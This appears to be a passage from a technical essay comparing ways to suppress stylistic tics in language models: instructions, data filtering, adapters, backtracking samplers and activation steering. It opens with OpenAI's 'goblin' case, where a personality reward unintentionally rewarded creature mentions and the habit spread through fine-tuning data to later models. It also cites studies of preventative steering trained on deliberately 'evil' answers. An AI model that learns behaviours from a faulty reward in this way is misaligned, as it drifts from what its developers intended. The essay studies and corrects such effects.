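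The system prompt explained only part of this. During reinforcement learning, a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality had also encouraged mentions of the creatures. OpenAI compared answers to the same problems with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, answers containing either word tended to receive a higher reward.

Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. OpenAI suggests a feedback loop in which the reward made the words more common in the model's answers, some of those answers became SFT examples, and those examples taught the habit more widely. The SFT data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and the company identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related tics. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate, so a filter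 that deleted every example with an unusual animal would have removed good examples.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward and filtered examples containing creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Employees testing it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, noticed its references to goblins at once, and the company added an instruction to suppress them.

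The case supports the argument about timing, because changes to the reward and the data came too late for GPT-5.5, while an instruction could take effect immediately. It also suggests that removing the original source of a tic may not be enough. GPT-5.5 launched without a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. A developer who finds a faulty reward should therefore also check the training data for examples written by earlier models trained with that reward.

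How much each remedy helped is much less clear. OpenAI attributes a drop in GPT-5.4 Thinking's mentions of goblins to the end of the Nerdy personality, which is plausible because that personality had produced two-thirds of them. It gives no before-and-after figures for the Codex instruction, or for a model trained with both the new rewards and the filtered data. Even if such a model never mentioned goblins, we wouldn't know which of the two changes was responsible. Training four small models, two with one change each, one with both and one with neither, would separate their effects.

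Mentions of goblins are also as easy to filter out as the name Elara, so the case provides little evidence about filtering data for constructions such as "not X, but Y".

### Using the sampler to prepare training data

Paech and colleagues combine several methods in sequence. Their software lists the words and phrases a model overuses, the backtracking sampler suppresses them and records the alternatives, and FTPO trains an adapter on these records. Once the adapter is trained, the operator can switch off the sampler.

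To catch patterns that replace those on the list, the software can recount overused patterns after the sampler's first round and add new ones. The published settings for the 2,000-pattern list don't allow these additions.

In a comparison of overused words and phrases, Gemma after FTPO was closer to human authors than any other model was. This is encouraging, but its training had targeted the same kind of list that the comparison used.

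An operator could also keep the sampler on after training. With 1,000 banned patterns, FTPO removed 94.4% of them from Gemma's stories, while the sampler alone needed about 3.2 times the usual computing. If the extra work is proportional to the number of banned patterns the model writes, training would reduce it from 220% to

$$2.2 \times (1 - 0.944) \approx 0.12$$

or about 12%. The sampler would then catch the remaining phrases at a modest cost. This calculation ignores the time spent searching the text, and Paech and colleagues tested the methods only singly, so the true saving could be smaller. Still, I think it is one of the better reasons to combine two methods, because the first makes the second affordable.

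### Persona vectors in data screening and training

Steering can also support training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes *persona vectors*, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025. These are steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy. Software can build one from a plain-language description of the trait. Developers can use the vector during generation, to screen training data, or while the model trains.

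To screen training data, a developer would run the examples through a model and look for those whose activations lie far along the vector. This could find a trait that has no fixed wording. But Subbiah and colleagues expect it to be unreliable when the training data differs from the texts used to build the vector, because their own vectors often weakened on new tasks. For example, screening with a vector built from answers to short questions might miss needless corrections in summaries.

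In *preventative steering*, the developer adds the unwanted trait to the model's activations during training so that the weights do not learn it. Suppose the activations have a component of 3 along the direction for emphatic corrections, and fitting the new training examples requires a component of 8. Ordinary fine-tuning would change the weights until the component reached 8. If the developer adds a vector that supplies the missing 5, fine-tuning no longer has to change the weights to raise the component. When the developer removes the vector after training, the component returns to 3.

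Steering a model with a style vector during training might let it learn useful facts from answers full of needless corrections without learning to make such corrections, whereas removing those answers from the training data would discard the facts too. However, if the vector also represented confidence or thoroughness, it could stop the model from learning those as well.

The method is easy to combine with adapters. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) trained a rank-64 adapter on 4,681 deliberately "evil" answers while holding the original weights and the steering vector fixed. A run took about 15 minutes on one H100 graphics card.

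Two other studies have useful designs for testing it. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) compares preventative steering with other protective training methods in nine setups, scoring each on both the trait the model should avoid and the one it should learn. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) varies the steering coefficient from 0 to 3 and measures general knowledge and responses to harmful requests. A coefficient of 0 is ordinary fine-tuning, so the design separates the effect of steering from that of training. These experiments concern personality and behaviour, so someone would need to repeat them with a style tic.

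### Adding steering to a written instruction

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, tested steering with and without a written instruction. They built each vector from the difference in activations between requests with the instruction and the same requests without it, then applied it to four models with up to 9 billion parameters.

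For instructions about format, such as writing only in lowercase, steering alone raised compliance from about 10% to about 30%. The written instruction alone produced 60 to 90% compliance, and adding steering noticeably improved this in two of the four models. Steering was more consistently useful for length. When the researchers gave Phi-3 limits ranging from one to five sentences, a vector for brevity improved compliance at every limit.

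Their experiment on excluding words is the closest to removing a tic. They first built a vector from instructions to avoid a particular word, but adding it made the word more likely. They then built a vector from instructions to include the word and subtracted it. This made unwanted words less frequent, even when the prompt already prohibited them. In one example, a user asked about the steps for a task and told the model to avoid the word "step". The model wrote "By following these steps" with the instruction alone, and "By following this comprehensive guide" with steering added.

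The first vector's failure is also some evidence that naming a word can prompt the model to use it. But that vector was taken from the instruction, and the written instruction itself may still work.

Adding steering to an instruction slightly lowered the quality ratings GPT-4o gave three of the four models, and in a few cases steering produced nonsense or repetition. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) tries to avoid this by checking how plausible the output is at each step and adjusting the steering strength accordingly.

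Methods can also work against each other. In Cho and colleagues' experiment, a steering vector for expertise partly cancelled a written request for concision. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) tested steering alongside system prompts that encouraged or discouraged the same behaviour. Its method matched or beat the alternatives in both cases, but the best methods tied where the target answer was already almost certain. The study measured the probabilities of multiple-choice answers, so its results may not apply to prose.

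### How two effects might add up

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a formula for how steering combines with examples in the prompt. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 examples of how a certain persona would answer yes-or-no questions, steered it towards or away from that persona, and measured the probability $p$ that it answered as the persona would. Their formula is

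$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + a\,c + \gamma N^k$$

where $c$ is the steering coefficient and $N$ the number of examples. The constant $b$ reflects the model's starting tendency, $a$ and $\gamma$ set the strength of the two influences, and $k$ is below 1 because each further example adds less. The left-hand side is the *log-odds*. Since the two effects add in log-odds, they multiply the odds.

The formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with held-out results across five personas. The formula applies only to moderate steering, and Bigelow and colleagues tested examples rather than instructions about style.

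If two methods for reducing denials combined in the same way, they could do more harm together than separate tests would suggest. Suppose each lowers the log-odds of "not" by 2. The table shows the probability of "not" where a denial is optional and where the model would otherwise be very likely to write one because the reader needs it.

| Methods in use | Optional denial | Needed denial |
|---|---|---|
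| Neither | 40% | 95% |
| Either one alone | 8% | 72% |
| Both | 1% | 26% |

Either method alone would usually keep the needed denial, but the two together would usually remove it. A developer who tested each method separately could easily miss this.

Combining several steering vectors causes similar problems. Subbiah and colleagues combined two style vectors in five ways. Single vectors scored about 76 out of 100 for expressing their trait in Qwen and 72 in Llama, but pairs averaged between 37 and 56 in Qwen and between 46 and 57 in Llama. Applying the vectors at different layers also reduced coherence to 41 and 48 out of 100. Averaging vectors of equal length kept the text more coherent. With four vectors, most methods produced text that expressed the traits weakly or not at all.

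Stolfo and colleagues had more success when they steered Phi-3 towards two instructions at once, also at different layers. This may be because Subbiah and colleagues had tuned each vector for the strongest effect that still left the text coherent, so adding a second vector at full strength could easily make the text incoherent. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) also points out that one vector can disturb the activations that the next one depends on. Developers should therefore expect to retune each method after adding another.

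### When the combination overcorrects

No one appears to have tested the whole stack against its best single part, so its advantage is still a guess. Boggia's figures for Italian essays illustrate how it could overshoot. The written instruction reduced the density from 56.9 to 17.2, leaving 30%. The adapter at a scale of 0.75 reduced it from 51.3 to 12.3, leaving 24%. If those effects multiplied, using both would give

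$$56.9 \times \frac{17.2}{56.9} \times \frac{12.3}{51.3} \approx 4.1$$

corrections per 10,000 words, about a third of the human rate of 12. This is only an illustration, because the instruction results come from Claude and the adapter results from Qwen. The two methods might also remove mostly the same corrections. If the instruction removed nothing that the adapter would have left, the density would be about 14, and adding the instruction would have achieved nothing.

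With the instruction in place, an adapter would need to remove only about 30% of the remaining corrections to bring 17.2 down to 12, so the right scale would probably be lower than for the adapter alone. The two larger Claude models stopped using the construction when told to, so further suppression would be pointless for them.

Combining methods also makes faults harder to trace. If a patient's answer omits that the pain comes from the hip, the cause could be the training data, the adapter, the sampler or their combination. Four methods, each on or off, give 16 combinations. Comparing them all on one model would take about 1.3 million words, at the 83,000 words per condition estimated earlier. Human raters would also have to judge the corrections.

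### An order for adding methods

It takes fewer resources to add one method at a time and keep it only if it improves on the best result so far. The order below starts with the methods that are easiest to undo. The exception is correcting the data, which a developer who trains models should do as soon as a training run is due.

| Method | When to add it | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | First, for any tic the user can describe | Compare the same prompts with and without it, including late in long conversations |
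| Cleaner data and rewards | When the developer controls training and finds the tic in the examples or rewards | Train small models with and without the change, and count the tic after every stage |
| SFT adapter | When the instruction leaves the density above the human rate | Compare the instruction, the adapter and both, each adjusted to the same density |
| Backtracking sampler | When a fixed phrase still appears too often | Measure the slowdown, and check that users can still ask for the phrase |
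| Activation steering | When a single request needs a style that is hard to describe | Compare it with a tailored instruction, checking fluency and facts |

Every test should include prompts that call for a correction, as in the experiment proposed earlier. If two methods together work no better than one of them alone at the same density, the developer should drop the one that costs more or has worse side effects.

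The developer should also check whether older methods are still necessary. An instruction written for one model may be useless or harmful for a successor trained on cleaner data. OpenAI has published a command that starts Codex without its instructions about goblins, so anyone with access can give GPT-5.5 the same tasks with and without those instructions and compare how often it mentions creatures.
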